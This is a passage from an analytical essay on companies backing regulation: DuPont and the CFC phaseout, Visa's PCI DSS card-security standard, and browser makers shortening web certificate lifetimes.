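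In London in June 1990, the treaty's members agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000. By then DuPont was no longer the most ambitious company. The Europeans had proposed 1997, which DuPont doubted was possible. But once its new products were closer to market, DuPont wanted to go faster. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that it had moved its own deadline to 1996, and in the same year its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the official timetable. In Copenhagen in 1992, the members brought the treaty's deadline forward to 1996.

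Falkner probably gives the companies slightly too much credit when he ranks their decisions above any scientific or political development. American lawmakers were already calling for a stricter treaty in November 1987, and by August 1988 a Senate committee was considering a bill to cut CFCs by 95 percent by 1996. DuPont's pledge made such proposals look practicable, which made it hard for other producers to keep calling them impossible. A ban might well have come without the pledge, but later.

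### Science, profit or fear of a stricter law

DuPont said it acted because of the science. Heckert recalled that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". Another official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. According to Abbotts (1990), in *Making of the Ozone Hole*, Glas went home and told his children about the decision, which they thought was fantastic. The timing gives DuPont's account some support, because the panel's report is the obvious change between the company's refusal on 4 March and its pledge on 24 March.

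It does not explain DuPont's actions in 1986, however. Bedsole's testimony could be true and still prove little, because DuPont had already worked out the commercial side two years earlier. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the pledge only accelerated a transition that began then. Falkner adds that the panel's report did not dictate any policy. Most of the industries that used CFCs, which had no substitutes to sell, read the same findings and went on defending the 50 percent limit.

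The company's research spending shows how closely its interest in substitutes followed the prospect of regulation:

| Period | DuPont's spending on substitutes | Prospect of tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | About $70 million in total | High, after the American aerosol ban |
| Early 1980s | No funded programme | Low, with milder ozone forecasts |
| 1986–87 | New programme, reportedly $15 million | Rising, after the ozone hole |
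| 1988 | More than $30 million | High, with a treaty in place |
| 1989 | More than $45 million | Higher still, with a full ban under discussion |

The figures come from Falkner, except for the $15 million, which DuPont's spokeswoman said in September 1987 the company had "already spent". She did not say over what period. If she meant all its work since the 1970s, Falkner's $70 million is far too high. The later figures are more reliable, and they rise as the law tightens. DuPont therefore seems to have needed a credible law before it would pay to develop a replacement, rather than having already invented one and looking for a law to help sell it.

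The potential gain was large. If substitutes replaced 40 percent of the old volume of CFCs, the most that DuPont hoped to supply with HCFCs, revenue would double at 5 times the old price and quadruple at 10 times, the range given by Maxwell and Briscoe. DuPont's spokeswoman gave the press a lower range of 2 to 5 times. At twice the price, revenue would fall by a fifth, so the gain was less certain on the company's public figures. The substitutes also needed complex processes and plants that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which would reduce profits. But only a few large firms could build such plants, and with fewer competitors they could expect better margins. Greenpeace quotes Glas as saying that with 70 percent of a $3 billion market about to disappear by regulation, there was "a tremendous market potential".

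DuPont changed sides more than thirty years after the basic patent protection on CFCs ended, so expiring patents, though a popular explanation, do not account for the timing. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme, was quoted in 1990 as saying that the industry supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced them, but the dates are better evidence than their denial. According to Salem Press, commercial production of the first Freon began in December 1930 and General Motors received an American patent in 1935. At 17 years from grant, that patent ran out in 1952. An industry survey from around 1960, *The Organic Fluorochemicals Industry*, lists three other American manufacturers of such chemicals besides DuPont. Patents on particular manufacturing processes may have lasted longer. Tolba was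 right that the patents had expired, which helps explain why CFCs earned so little and why a new, patentable product was attractive.

Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the treaty could turn a marginal business into a lucrative one. Falkner calls it "very much a second best solution" for producers, who had fought regulation for over a decade and then paid heavily to switch. The two accounts are compatible because they compare the treaty with different things. DuPont would probably have been happiest if no one had ever suspected CFCs of causing harm. But by 1986 it had to choose between a treaty that also bound ICI and Atochem and an American law that did not, like the one it had faced in the 1970s.

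CFCs also provided only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so guessing wrong about substitutes would not have endangered the company. The evidence is consistent with DuPont taking the science seriously once its commercial interest allowed it to. It gives much weaker support to the idea that DuPont would have backed the treaty at a lasting loss.

### How the law turned on its champion

Limiting production raises the price of what firms can still make. The EPA gave CFC makers free production quotas in proportion to their 1986 output, and estimated that they could collect $7.2 billion in extra profit. It worried that they would delay substitutes to keep collecting it. In the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*, Steed replied that DuPont expected no windfall and that a fee would only slow the search for alternatives.

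Staff economists at the Federal Trade Commission disagreed. In *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), they recommended auctioning the quotas, so that the Treasury would receive their value and firms would have less reason to lobby for a larger share. They also warned that producers holding many permits might restrict output and raise prices further. Only five American firms made the chemicals, and a newcomer would have to buy its permits from them.

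Congress chose a tax, which took effect in January 1990. A statutory note reproduced by Counsel Stack shows that the tax dates from a law of December 1989, not from the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, to which Maxwell and Briscoe attribute it. By 1995 the basic rate had reached $5.35 a pound. Sara Boroshok, an economist at the Internal Revenue Service, explains in *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995* that production limits would have raised prices with or without a tax, and that the tax captured revenue that would otherwise have gone to producers. Receipts from all ozone-depleting chemicals fell from $757 million in 1993 to $515 million in 1995 because sales fell faster than the rate rose. The tax did help DuPont in one way, by making CFCs more expensive and so making substitutes easier to sell.

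Restrictions on the substitutes were more serious. DuPont had invested heavily in HCFCs, and environmental groups wanted to ban many of them. The company told Congress that other technologies would not be ready in time and that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990, with an eventual ban on HCFC-22. DuPont had more success abroad, where the London agreement set only a voluntary end date of 2040. The phaseout later became binding, and in 1995 members settled on 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment.

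Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between DuPont and the environmental movement a coalition of "the green and the greedy". The idea is close to Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, but they offer it as practical advice to regulators and campaigners, who should enlist companies that would gain from a rule. DuPont's experience suggests that such coalitions last only while both sides want the same rule. Environmentalists wanted to protect the ozone layer, and once CFCs were being phased out, the chemicals that DuPont hoped to sell next became the obvious target.

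Customers also disappointed DuPont by finding other ways to replace CFCs. Electronics firms used a solvent called CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and this was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1988, while DuPont was still looking for a replacement, AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced that a cleaner made from natural ingredients could do the job. Other companies changed their processes so the boards no longer needed cleaning. One environmental manager said that "the writing was on the wall" and that his firm preferred to move at its own pace. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European aerosol makers skipped HCFCs and moved to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper.

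Refrigeration went better for the chemical industry, but not everywhere. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. By 1996 such models had 90 percent of the German household market, which undercut Hoechst's plans for HFCs. American safety rules kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out of the United States. The treaty prohibited CFCs but could not make anyone buy DuPont's alternative, which is the main weakness of relying on this kind of law alone to create a market.

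### Who paid

The large producers did well as a group, though less well than they had hoped. Each planned to specialise in certain compounds, which limited competition between them. Small CFC makers could not afford the research or the new plants, and those in developing countries were in the worst position. Industrialised countries had consumed more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs, and developing countries argued in 1990 that they should not have to pay for a problem they had not caused. They agreed in return for a fund to help with the costs and a promise of easier access to technology. They did not get compulsory licensing, so DuPont and its competitors could still decide who made the new chemicals.

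Developing countries had extra time and could use CFCs until 2010. Greenpeace saw this as a benefit to producers, who could keep selling an obsolete product there. It pointed to a 1992 DuPont advertisement that promised to stop sales as soon as possible, but only in "the US and other developed countries".

The phase-out also burdened some customers in rich countries. Around 140 million American cars had air conditioners that needed CFCs, and carmakers did not plan to introduce the replacement until 1994, the year DuPont intended to stop making CFCs. After the carmakers lobbied Washington, the government asked DuPont to continue production for another year. The request was awkward because the government had spent several years urging the industry to move faster.

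### From HFCs to HFOs

HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they trap heat, often more than a thousand times as effectively as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Maxwell and Briscoe noted in 1997 that some car executives already doubted whether HFC-134a, the new standard for air conditioning, would remain acceptable. The industry again moved from opposing regulation to supporting it, this time more quickly.

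HCFCs were phased out first. In September 2007, ahead of a meeting of the treaty's members, DuPont urged them to end HCFC use sooner, according to Reliable Plant's *DuPont advocates accelerated phaseout of HCFCs*. DuPont had defended long-term use of HCFCs in the 1990s, but by 2007 it had had well over a decade to sell HFCs in their place.

HFCs were the next chemicals to be restricted. A 2006 European Union directive required refrigerants with a lower warming effect in cars. According to Harvard D3's *DuPont and Honeywell*, a student essay from 2016, the two companies responded by developing a new family together, the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which they then sold separately. Honeywell's version had a warming effect 99.7 percent lower than its predecessor's. Competitors complained, and European antitrust authorities investigated the partnership. Unlike the toxicity programmes of the 1980s,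 which included more than a dozen companies and stayed out of product development, this collaboration had two market leaders developing a product together.

In October 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down HFCs worldwide. Honeywell had been among the first companies to call for the change, and Chemours, the company DuPont had created to take over its refrigerant business, also supported it. Both had a replacement ready to sell, unlike DuPont in 1986.

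The patent explanation fits this case much better than the first. *Ten Myths About IPRs and the Montreal Protocol* (2016), published by the American climate policy centre C2ES, found that many patents on HFC substitutes date from the 2000s and would expire in the 2020s. It cites one that DuPont filed in India on a way of making HFO-1234yf, the new refrigerant for cars. The companies were therefore asking for a binding law while their patents on the products that would benefit from it still had years left.

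## Making compliance a condition of access: Visa and payment-card security

DuPont needed a treaty because it could not order ICI or Atochem to cut production. Visa had more direct control because any business that wanted to take its cards had to accept its terms. In 2001 Visa made a security standard one of those terms, and by 2006 four competing card networks had added the same standard to theirs.

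### Who pays for a stolen card number

A card payment involves several businesses besides the shop. The customer's bank, called the issuing bank, provides the card. The shop, called the merchant, has an account with an acquiring bank, which collects card payments for it. A network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages and money between the two banks and sets rules for both. Many merchants also hire a company called a processor to handle the card data.

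In 2009, Visa connected 1.6 billion cards, 29 million merchants and about 16,600 financial institutions, according to testimony by Joseph Majka, its head of fraud control, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). Visa does not issue cards or lend money itself.

American consumers rarely pay for card fraud. Federal law caps their loss on a stolen credit card at $50, and Visa's rules waive that too. Majka said that the issuing banks bear most of the loss, but merchants disagreed. If a customer disputes a charge and the merchant can't produce the paperwork, the issuing bank takes the money back in a chargeback. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation, a trade association, said online merchants were liable for every charge that a customer or bank challenged. Neither man gave a total for either side's losses,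 so it is hard to say who was right.

When a business loses card data, other businesses often bear the cost. Suppose hackers copy card numbers from a restaurant's computer and use them to buy televisions. The losses fall on the electronics shop and the banks that issued the cards, none of which has a contract with the restaurant. The restaurant would pay the full cost of better security and receive little of the benefit, so it has the same reason to do nothing as the firms in the hypothetical two-firm market. A card network can change this by imposing security rules on the restaurant through the restaurant's bank.

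### From several programmes to one standard

Visa USA developed its Cardholder Information Security Program in 1999 to protect online purchases, according to HelpSystems' *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard (DSS)*. In June 2001 it extended the programme to shops and to mail and telephone orders, and made it mandatory. Other accounts date the programme to 2000 or 2001, probably counting from its launch or from the mandate. The programme also applied to very small businesses. Fuel Oil News' *Credit Card Data Security* (2008) told heating-oil dealers they had to comply however few card payments they took.

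Fraud was the obvious motive. Van Oosten's *The History of PCI Security* reports that two networks lost more than $750 million to online fraud between 1988 and 1999. Online shopping barely existed for the first half of that period, so the figure probably includes other kinds of card fraud.

Visa's competitors wrote their own rules. Mastercard had a Site Data Protection programme, and American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB each had their own. The programmes shared an aim but used different documents and definitions, so a shop that took every card had to prove much the same thing several times.

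In December 2004 Visa and Mastercard told their member banks about a joint rule, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A Mastercard vice-president called security "a noncompetitive issue" in SC Media's *Visa and MasterCard act to align data protection*. American Express, Discover, Diners Club and JCB also endorsed the standard. A Visa executive said in Hospitality Technology's *Credit Report* that a merchant could now pass one check and all six networks would accept the result.

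The standard's twelve requirements include installing a firewall, changing equipment's default passwords, encrypting card numbers sent over public networks, giving each user a separate login and logging all access to card data. The most important rule bars merchants from storing the full contents of a card's magnetic stripe after a purchase, because thieves can use that data to copy the card.

Accounts differ on Mastercard's role in creating the PCI DSS. Van Oosten writes that Visa developed the first version and released it under its own brand, then worked with Mastercard on later updates. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)?* (2012) describes the original as an alignment of the two companies' programmes, and Visa's *Security Standards* describes it as a cooperative effort. Van Oosten is probably right about the text itself,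 since the 2004 document carried Visa's copyright and its twelve requirements came from Visa's programmes.

However, Mastercard oversaw part of the checking. TaoSecurity's *Payment Card Industry Security Guidelines*, an April 2005 blog post, reports that Visa kept the list of approved security assessors, while Mastercard approved the companies that scanned merchants' networks for weaknesses and charged them $5,000 each. Visa seems to have led on the content, but the standard could not have replaced the separate programmes without Mastercard's agreement.

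Mastercard had little reason to refuse. In the two-firm market, each firm paid for its own compliance and hoped to benefit from the other's. Here merchants paid most of the cost, and they couldn't easily refuse a strict network's cards. Michael Jones, chief information officer of the craft chain Michaels, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that a retailer like his could not survive without taking Visa. In the terms of the earlier model, *c* and *s* were both close to zero for a network, so even a small benefit made adoption worthwhile without a penalty.

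The main obstacle among the networks was therefore duplication. Like Farrell and Simcoe's firms choosing between two designs, the networks stood to gain by matching, but each may have preferred its own design. Visa got the design it preferred. The case is good evidence that a champion can impose a rule on businesses that depend on it, but much weaker evidence of how to win over a competitor that would save money by refusing.

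In September 2006 the five largest networks set up the PCI Security Standards Council to own and update the standard. Visa gave up control of the text, but it and the other networks kept their own enforcement programmes. By 2009 more than 500 merchants, banks and other organisations had joined the council to comment on drafts, and its 21-member advisory board included Walmart and British Airways. Jones objected that the card companies and banks kept all the power over rules and fines, and that the council was "not an industry standards body".

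### How the rule reaches a shop

The council has no contract with any merchant and can't fine one. The standard reaches a shop in stages:

1. Each network's rules make the acquiring banks responsible for the merchants and processors they bring in.
2. The acquiring bank writes the standard into its contract with the merchant.
3. The merchant proves compliance every year. Large merchants hire an assessor whom the council has approved, and small ones certify themselves. Approved companies also scan networks every quarter.
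4. If the merchant falls short, the network can impose fines or stop it from taking cards.
5. If hackers steal card data, Visa can make the acquiring bank reimburse the issuing banks for counterfeit fraud and some of their expenses. The acquiring bank can then try to recover the money from the merchant.

Visa can therefore police 29 million merchants through a few thousand banks. It has less control than a browser maker, whose software can check a website's certificate on every visit, because Visa depends on other companies to check merchants' security and report what they find.

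Visa also set aside $20 million to reward the largest American merchants that complied. From October 2007, an acquiring bank could qualify for lower interchange, the fee it pays the issuing bank on each purchase, only if its merchants met the standard. Visa also published a list of compliant processors and other service providers, and Majka called this list the main incentive for those companies. By March 2009, about 90 percent of large American merchants and 80 percent of service providers had passed a compliance check.

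Fines alone would probably not have achieved this. The council publishes no schedule of fines, but Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, cite industry estimates of $5,000 to $100,000 a month, or up to $1.2 million a year. Yvette Clarke, the congresswoman who chaired the 2009 hearing, put the cost of compliance at up to $18 million a year for the largest merchants. A retailer facing that cost would pay the fines if they were its only concern. A small shop that could comply for $20,000 a year would do so even at the lowest rate, $60,000 a year.

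Large merchants have more to lose from a breach. Suppose a breach would cost a retailer $200 million and compliance cuts the yearly chance of one from 12 percent to 3 percent. Compliance is then worth $18 million a year, just enough to cover Clarke's highest figure for its cost. If it cuts the risk by less, a retailer facing that cost would do better not to comply, unless it also fears losing the right to take cards.

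Networks can't easily use that last threat against a popular retailer, because they and the acquiring bank earn fees on its sales. Park and Hastings argue that acquiring banks hesitate to punish merchants for fear of losing them as clients. Other gatekeepers that earn money from the firms they police, such as cloud companies with AI developers as customers, would face the same conflict of interest.

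Processors are easier to replace. In 2005 CardSystems Solutions disclosed a breach that had exposed about 40 million card numbers. It had kept data the rules required it to delete, and Visa and American Express announced they would bar it from handling their cards. Visa was milder in 2009, after thefts at the processors Heartland Payment Systems and RBS WorldPay. It removed both from its public list until they passed a new check, and did not penalise merchants that kept using them.

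### Lawmakers and merchants

State legislatures gave legal force to some or all of the standard, which the card networks could rewrite. Minnesota passed a law in 2007 that barred merchants from keeping magnetic-stripe data after a purchase and let banks recover their costs from those that did. Nevada went further in 2009 and required businesses that accept cards to comply with PCI DSS itself. A 2010 law in Washington State made large merchants and processors liable to banks for breaches caused by their carelessness, but exempted those with a current certificate of compliance.

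At the March 2009 hearing, Clarke described a breach at the grocery chain Hannaford Brothers, which learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using card numbers from its network and received its certificate of compliance the next day. Clarke said the standard was not worthless but could not keep a company secure. Bennie Thompson, the chairman of the full committee, doubted that Congress could keep relying on rules the industry wrote and enforced. CU Times' *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (2009) reported that lawmakers raised the possibility of federal legislation if the industry could not police itself.

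Jones and Hogan spoke for the merchants, and Majka and the council's general manager, Bob Russo, defended the standard.

| Merchants' complaint | Reply from Visa or the council |
|---|---|
| Rules on disputed charges force merchants to keep the card numbers that thieves want | Visa does not require it, and a receipt with a shortened number is enough |
| Banks refuse encrypted card data, so merchants have to decrypt it before sending it | Visa accepts encrypted data, but requiring encryption on private networks would cost merchants too much |
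| The rules are vague, so nobody knows whether all 40,000 Michaels employees must sign a security policy | More than 500 organisations help to improve the rules, and Michaels never joined them |
| The standard moves the cost of fraud from banks to retailers | Issuing banks still bear most fraud losses |

Both sides were probably right about whether merchants had to store card numbers. Visa did not require merchants to keep full card numbers, but merchants dealt with their acquiring banks, not with Visa. Jones explained that if a bank identifies a disputed sale only by its card number, the merchant has to keep the number or lose the money. In written answers after the hearing, Majka acknowledged that Visa was still working to stop some banks from asking for card numbers.

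The merchants had a stronger case on encryption. The Heartland thieves had taken card data while it was moving between computers on private networks, where the standard allowed companies to leave it unencrypted. Jones said that Michaels had spent three years asking its bank to accept encrypted data. Russo replied that none of the more than 350 organisations that commented on the standard in 2007 had asked for a rule requiring such encryption. That may be because the organisations that commented were the ones that would have had to pay for it.

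Hogan's more basic objection was that the networks should redesign the cards instead of asking millions of shops to guard them. Britain had begun moving to cards with a chip and a PIN, which make a stolen number harder to use. Clarke said British losses on card transactions fell from £219 million in 2004 to £73 million in 2007. Counterfeit fraud against British customers still rose by 46 percent in 2007, because thieves used copies of their cards in countries that did not use chips. According to Majka, banks and merchants usually share the cost of such a change. PCI DSS put more of the cost on merchants, so the networks and their banks had a financial reason to prefer it, whatever its merits.

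The merchants still did not want Congress to replace the private rules. Jones said "we do not need more laws", and complained that differing state rules had already made compliance harder. Russo noted that Congress had told federal agencies in 1995 to prefer private standards where possible. No federal card-security law followed. After hackers stole card data from the retail chain Target in 2013, witnesses at another hearing were also asked whether the voluntary standard was adequate, according to IEEE-USA InSight.

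### Evidence that the standard works

Clarke asked for hard evidence that PCI DSS had reduced breaches or fraud. Russo said the council did not keep statistics on breaches. He and Majka instead claimed that no company had been fully compliant when it was breached.

This claim is weaker than it sounds. Heartland had passed its annual check, and investigators found gaps only after the breach. The standard had more than 220 detailed requirements in 2009, so a careful search after a breach would probably find something missing at most companies. If few companies are fully compliant at any given moment, most victims will be non-compliant even if the standard does nothing to prevent breaches. Russo also noted that fraud rates were at historic lows, but Majka's testimony gave other possible reasons, such as software that scores each transaction for risk.

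The longest record of compliance comes from the telecoms company Verizon, whose consultants assess businesses against the standard. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) counts an organisation as fully compliant only if it has every required control in place at an interim check several months before its annual one. Its "control gap" is the average share of controls that were missing.

| Year | Fully compliant | Control gap |
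|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Park and Hastings use the 2022 figure to argue that compliance is surprisingly low. They set aside the 2023 figure of 14.3 percent, the latest in the report, because companies were then preparing for version 4.0, a major revision that took effect in March 2024. Verizon gives a similar explanation and considers it too early to tell whether the new version will improve compliance.

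Nearly all the organisations in the sample had passed an earlier check, and in 2022 they were missing only 3.2 percent of controls on average, so neither figure means that most companies ignore the standard. That average works out to about 4.7 percent for the two-thirds that fell short. The headline figure counts a company as a failure whether it has one lapse or fifty. Between 2016 and 2022 the share with a perfect score fell by 23 points, yet the average gap narrowed.

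The sample is also much smaller than it once was. In 2018 it was growing by about 400 assessment reports a year, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*. Verizon's percentages for 2022, such as 61.8, 64.7 and 88.2, all match whole numbers out of 34, so the 32.4 percent is probably 11 organisations. The 14.3 percent is probably 9 out of 63. The 34 organisations are not a random sample, since formal assessments leave out the many small merchants that certify themselves. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 49 percent.

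Breach investigations provide some evidence that particular controls matter. eWeek reported that, in Verizon's 2018 research, only 8.4 percent of organisations with a confirmed card breach had been meeting the requirement to log and monitor access. In 2023, 60.3 percent of the organisations that Verizon assessed met it in full. The two groups are years apart, and a company that neglects its logs probably neglects other controls, so logging may explain only part of the difference. A better test is hard to design because the standard covers every business that takes the major cards, leaving no obvious group of similar merchants for comparison. Park and Hastings say earlier work has shown that the standard reduces fraud, but they cite only a master's thesis and a book chapter.

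They also compare PCI DSS with HIPAA, which protects American health data, and with two European Union laws, GDPR on personal data and NIS2 on cybersecurity. To compare the sanctions, they calculate the largest fine that a company with Meta's revenue of $134.9 billion could face.

| Rules | Largest fine | "Success rate" | Basis of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | $1.2 million | 32% | Organisations with every control in place |
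| HIPAA | $8.4 million | 92% | Number of penalties |
| NIS2 | $2.7 billion | 70% | EU countries expected to have passed it into national law |
| GDPR | $5.4 billion | 87% | Number of penalties |

Park and Hastings see a link between heavier sanctions and better compliance, but the way they calculate the compliance rates in the last column undermines it. For HIPAA and GDPR, they divide the number of penalties by the number of organisations, multiply by 10,000 and subtract the result from 1, so a regulator that never punished anyone would score 100 percent. The multiplier is also arbitrary, and using 50,000 instead would lower GDPR's rate for 2022 from 87 to 33 percent, about the same as PCI DSS. The NIS2 figure measures the actions of governments rather than companies.

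Park and Hastings's comparison of fines is more useful. It leaves out what a merchant may owe after a breach and the threat of losing card payments, but it shows that the fines alone are little threat to a large company. They don't recommend raising the fines, because merchants might stop taking cards. Instead, they propose that an independent body replace the acquiring banks in monitoring merchants and publish which merchants comply. Visa's list of compliant service providers is a partial precedent. It probably worked because merchants choosing a processor had a reason to read it, but it is less clear that shoppers would check such a list before buying groceries.

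## Setting a rule on one's own platform: Apple, Google and web certificates

A browser maker can enforce a rule without the banks and assessors that Visa relied on, because its own software checks the certificates. In 2020 Apple used this power to impose a certificate limit that an industry forum had twice voted down. Google had also used it earlier to make issuers publish the certificates they sign.

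### What a certificate does

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser must confirm it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank holds a secret number, called a private key, and a matching public key that anyone may see. A certificate is a file that links a public key to a web address. A company called a certificate authority, or issuer, checks that the applicant controls the address and signs the file. The browser checks the signature, the address and the expiry date, and the bank's server proves that it holds the private key.

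The browser accepts the signature only if the browser's maker trusts the issuer. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, each decide which issuers to trust. If a major browser doesn't trust an issuer, visitors see a warning instead of the site, so the issuer's certificates are of little use to websites. Mozilla refused to accept a company called DarkMatter as an issuer in 2019 because of its part in spying for the United Arab Emirates, according to Feisty Duck's *One Year Certificate Lifetimes Are Coming*.

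Any issuer that browsers trust can sign a certificate for any web address, so a careless issuer endangers even websites that have never dealt with it.

### Why lifetimes matter

A certificate is accurate on the day the issuer checks it. The web address may later change hands, and the previous owner can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. Someone who steals the private key can do the same. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) adds that long lifetimes delay the removal of weak technology. Phasing out certificates that relied on MD5, an insecure signing method, took five years because some were valid for that long.

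Issuers can cancel a certificate early, but browsers have no reliable way to find out. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains that looking up cancelled certificates means contacting an outside service, which slows pages down and often fails. The expiry date is written in the certificate, so every browser can enforce it.

Issuers can also reuse old checks. Under the rules in force in 2019, an issuer could rely on a check for up to 825 days and then sign a certificate valid for another 825. A mistake could therefore last about four and a half years.

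### Two lost votes

Issuers and browser makers have set common rules since 2005 in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body. Its main rule book is the Baseline Requirements, and auditors check issuers against it. A change passes only if two-thirds of voting issuers and more than half of voting browser makers support it, so either group can block a proposal.

| Ballot | Proposed limit | Issuers, yes–no | Browser makers, yes–no | Result |
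|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 398 days | 1–24 | 2–2 | Failed |
| March 2017 | 825 days | 24–0 | 5–0 | Passed |
| September 2019 | 398 days | 11–20 | 7–0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | 398 days, with other rules | 15–4 | 5–0 | Passed |
| April 2025 | 47 days, by 2029 | 25–0 | 4–0 | Passed |

Google's Ryan Sleevi proposed the first of these ballots, when the limit was 39 months. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) records that the only issuer in favour was Let's Encrypt, a non-profit whose free certificates already lasted 90 days. Among browser makers, Mozilla voted with Google, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Qihoo 360 voted against, and Apple abstained. Sleevi listed Apple among the members that found 13 months too short, in a summary of the objections that Richard (2017) quoted in reply.

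Issuers knew that Google might impose the limit even if the ballot failed. Robin Alden of the issuer Comodo, voting no, quoted a warning that the next step after a failed ballot would be to require the change "as part of a browser program". Alden (2017) then asked whether Google would impose the limit in Chrome anyway. Within weeks the issuers offered a compromise of 825 days, perhaps hoping to pre-empt a stricter rule. It passed with no votes against (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot 193*, 2017). Sleevi had called a limit of about that length "fundamentally unacceptably long", but Google voted for the compromise and didn't carry out the threat.

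Google probably held back partly because, if Chrome alone had rejected two-year certificates, some sites would have failed in Chrome but worked in Microsoft's and Apple's browsers, and users might have blamed Chrome. By the next vote that risk had mostly gone. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that all seven browser makers that voted supported a 398-day limit. The issuers defeated the ballot, but the public record of the vote showed every browser maker where its competitors stood.

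Of the 31 issuers that voted yes or no, 11 supported the proposal, which needed 21. DigiCert, a large issuer, missed the vote. In *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC22*, its representative, Jeremy (2019), apologised and wrote that the company would have voted yes, which would have made the total 12 out of 32.

### Apple imposes the limit

At a Forum meeting in February 2020, Apple's Clint Wilson reviewed the two defeats and announced that Apple would enforce the 398-day limit itself. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020), the limit would cover only certificates issued from 1 September, so no working site would break. Google's representative supported the move at the same meeting. Issuers had about six months to prepare, roughly the same notice period that several of them had called too short in 2017.

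Apple's announcement was untidy. Its written notice, *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Wilson, 2020), came almost two weeks later and left out what would happen to an issuer that broke the rule. DigiCert's Dean Coclin, who answered public enquiries for the Forum, drafted a reply saying there would be no penalty, but other members corrected it. Coclin (2020) then explained in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F* that Apple would reject the certificate and treat it as a breach of policy, and might stop trusting the issuer altogether. A committee would probably have settled the consequences before publishing the rule.

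Google followed in June, when its *Certificate Lifetimes* set the same limit and starting date for Chrome, with similar penalties. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson wrote that she would have preferred agreement in the Forum, but that "the ball is already rolling". In July Mozilla reported that every issuer in its programme intended to comply by September.

The CA/Browser Forum then voted on *Ballot SC031* (2020), which proposed copying the browser makers' own rules, including the 398-day limit, into the Baseline Requirements (Goodwin, 2020, *Certificate Lifetimes Reduced to One Year*). The ballot passed by 15 issuers to 4. Of the 20 issuers that had voted no in 2019, seven now voted yes, four voted no again, one abstained and eight did not vote. Some of the seven may have voted yes because they liked other parts of the ballot. But a no vote could no longer keep two-year certificates on sale, and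 Mozilla had said it would pursue the limit whatever the result.

Formal adoption by vote still mattered because auditors would then check Apple's rule. They do not normally check rules that exist only in a browser maker's policy.

### Why issuers could not hold out

A website uses the same certificate for every browser. If Apple accepts certificates lasting up to 398 days and everyone else accepts up to 825, a certificate that works everywhere can last only 398 days. The CA/Browser Forum wrote in the 2020 ballot that an issuer that wants several browsers to trust it has to meet the strictest of their rules.

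Safari had about 18 percent of the browser market, which Helme judged large enough to force the change. Suppose an online shop sells $1 million a year, 18 percent of it through Safari. A two-year certificate would save the shop one renewal every two years but put $180,000 of annual sales at risk. The shop will ask for a shorter certificate, and an issuer that offers only longer ones will lose the shop's business. Apple's rule also covered every app on its devices, so installing another browser on an iPhone did not avoid it.

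The rule also removed the risk that an issuer that shortened its certificates alone would lose impatient customers to competitors. This loss is the *s* of the two-firm market, and it fell to zero once nobody could sell a longer certificate to public websites. Consistent with this account, DigiCert supported shorter certificates while acknowledging that they worried its customers.

Apple bore little of the burden. It had to change its software and risk some complaints, while issuers had to change their systems and site operators had to renew certificates more often. This makes the case more like Visa's than DuPont's. Apple's direct competitors, the other browser makers, already wanted the rule.

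### From 398 days to 47

Apple abstained in 2017 on a proposal to limit certificate lifetimes to 398 days, then proposed a 47-day limit in 2025. Google had been promoting 90 days but voted for Apple's plan, according to *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (Davidson, 2025). Sectigo, formerly Comodo, endorsed the plan. At least ten of the 24 issuers that had rejected 398 days in 2017 accepted 47 in 2025. The other 15 yes votes included one from Visa, which also issues certificates.

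The steps come from *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). The last column gives the minimum number of renewals a year for an organisation with 1,000 certificates.

| Limit | Applies from | How it was set | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 months | April 2015 | Forum rules | 308 |
| 825 days | March 2018 | Issuers' compromise | 442 |
| 398 days | September 2020 | Apple, then the Forum | 917 |
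| 200 days | March 2026 | 2025 ballot | 1,825 |
| 100 days | March 2027 | 2025 ballot | 3,650 |
| 47 days | March 2029 | 2025 ballot | 7,766 |

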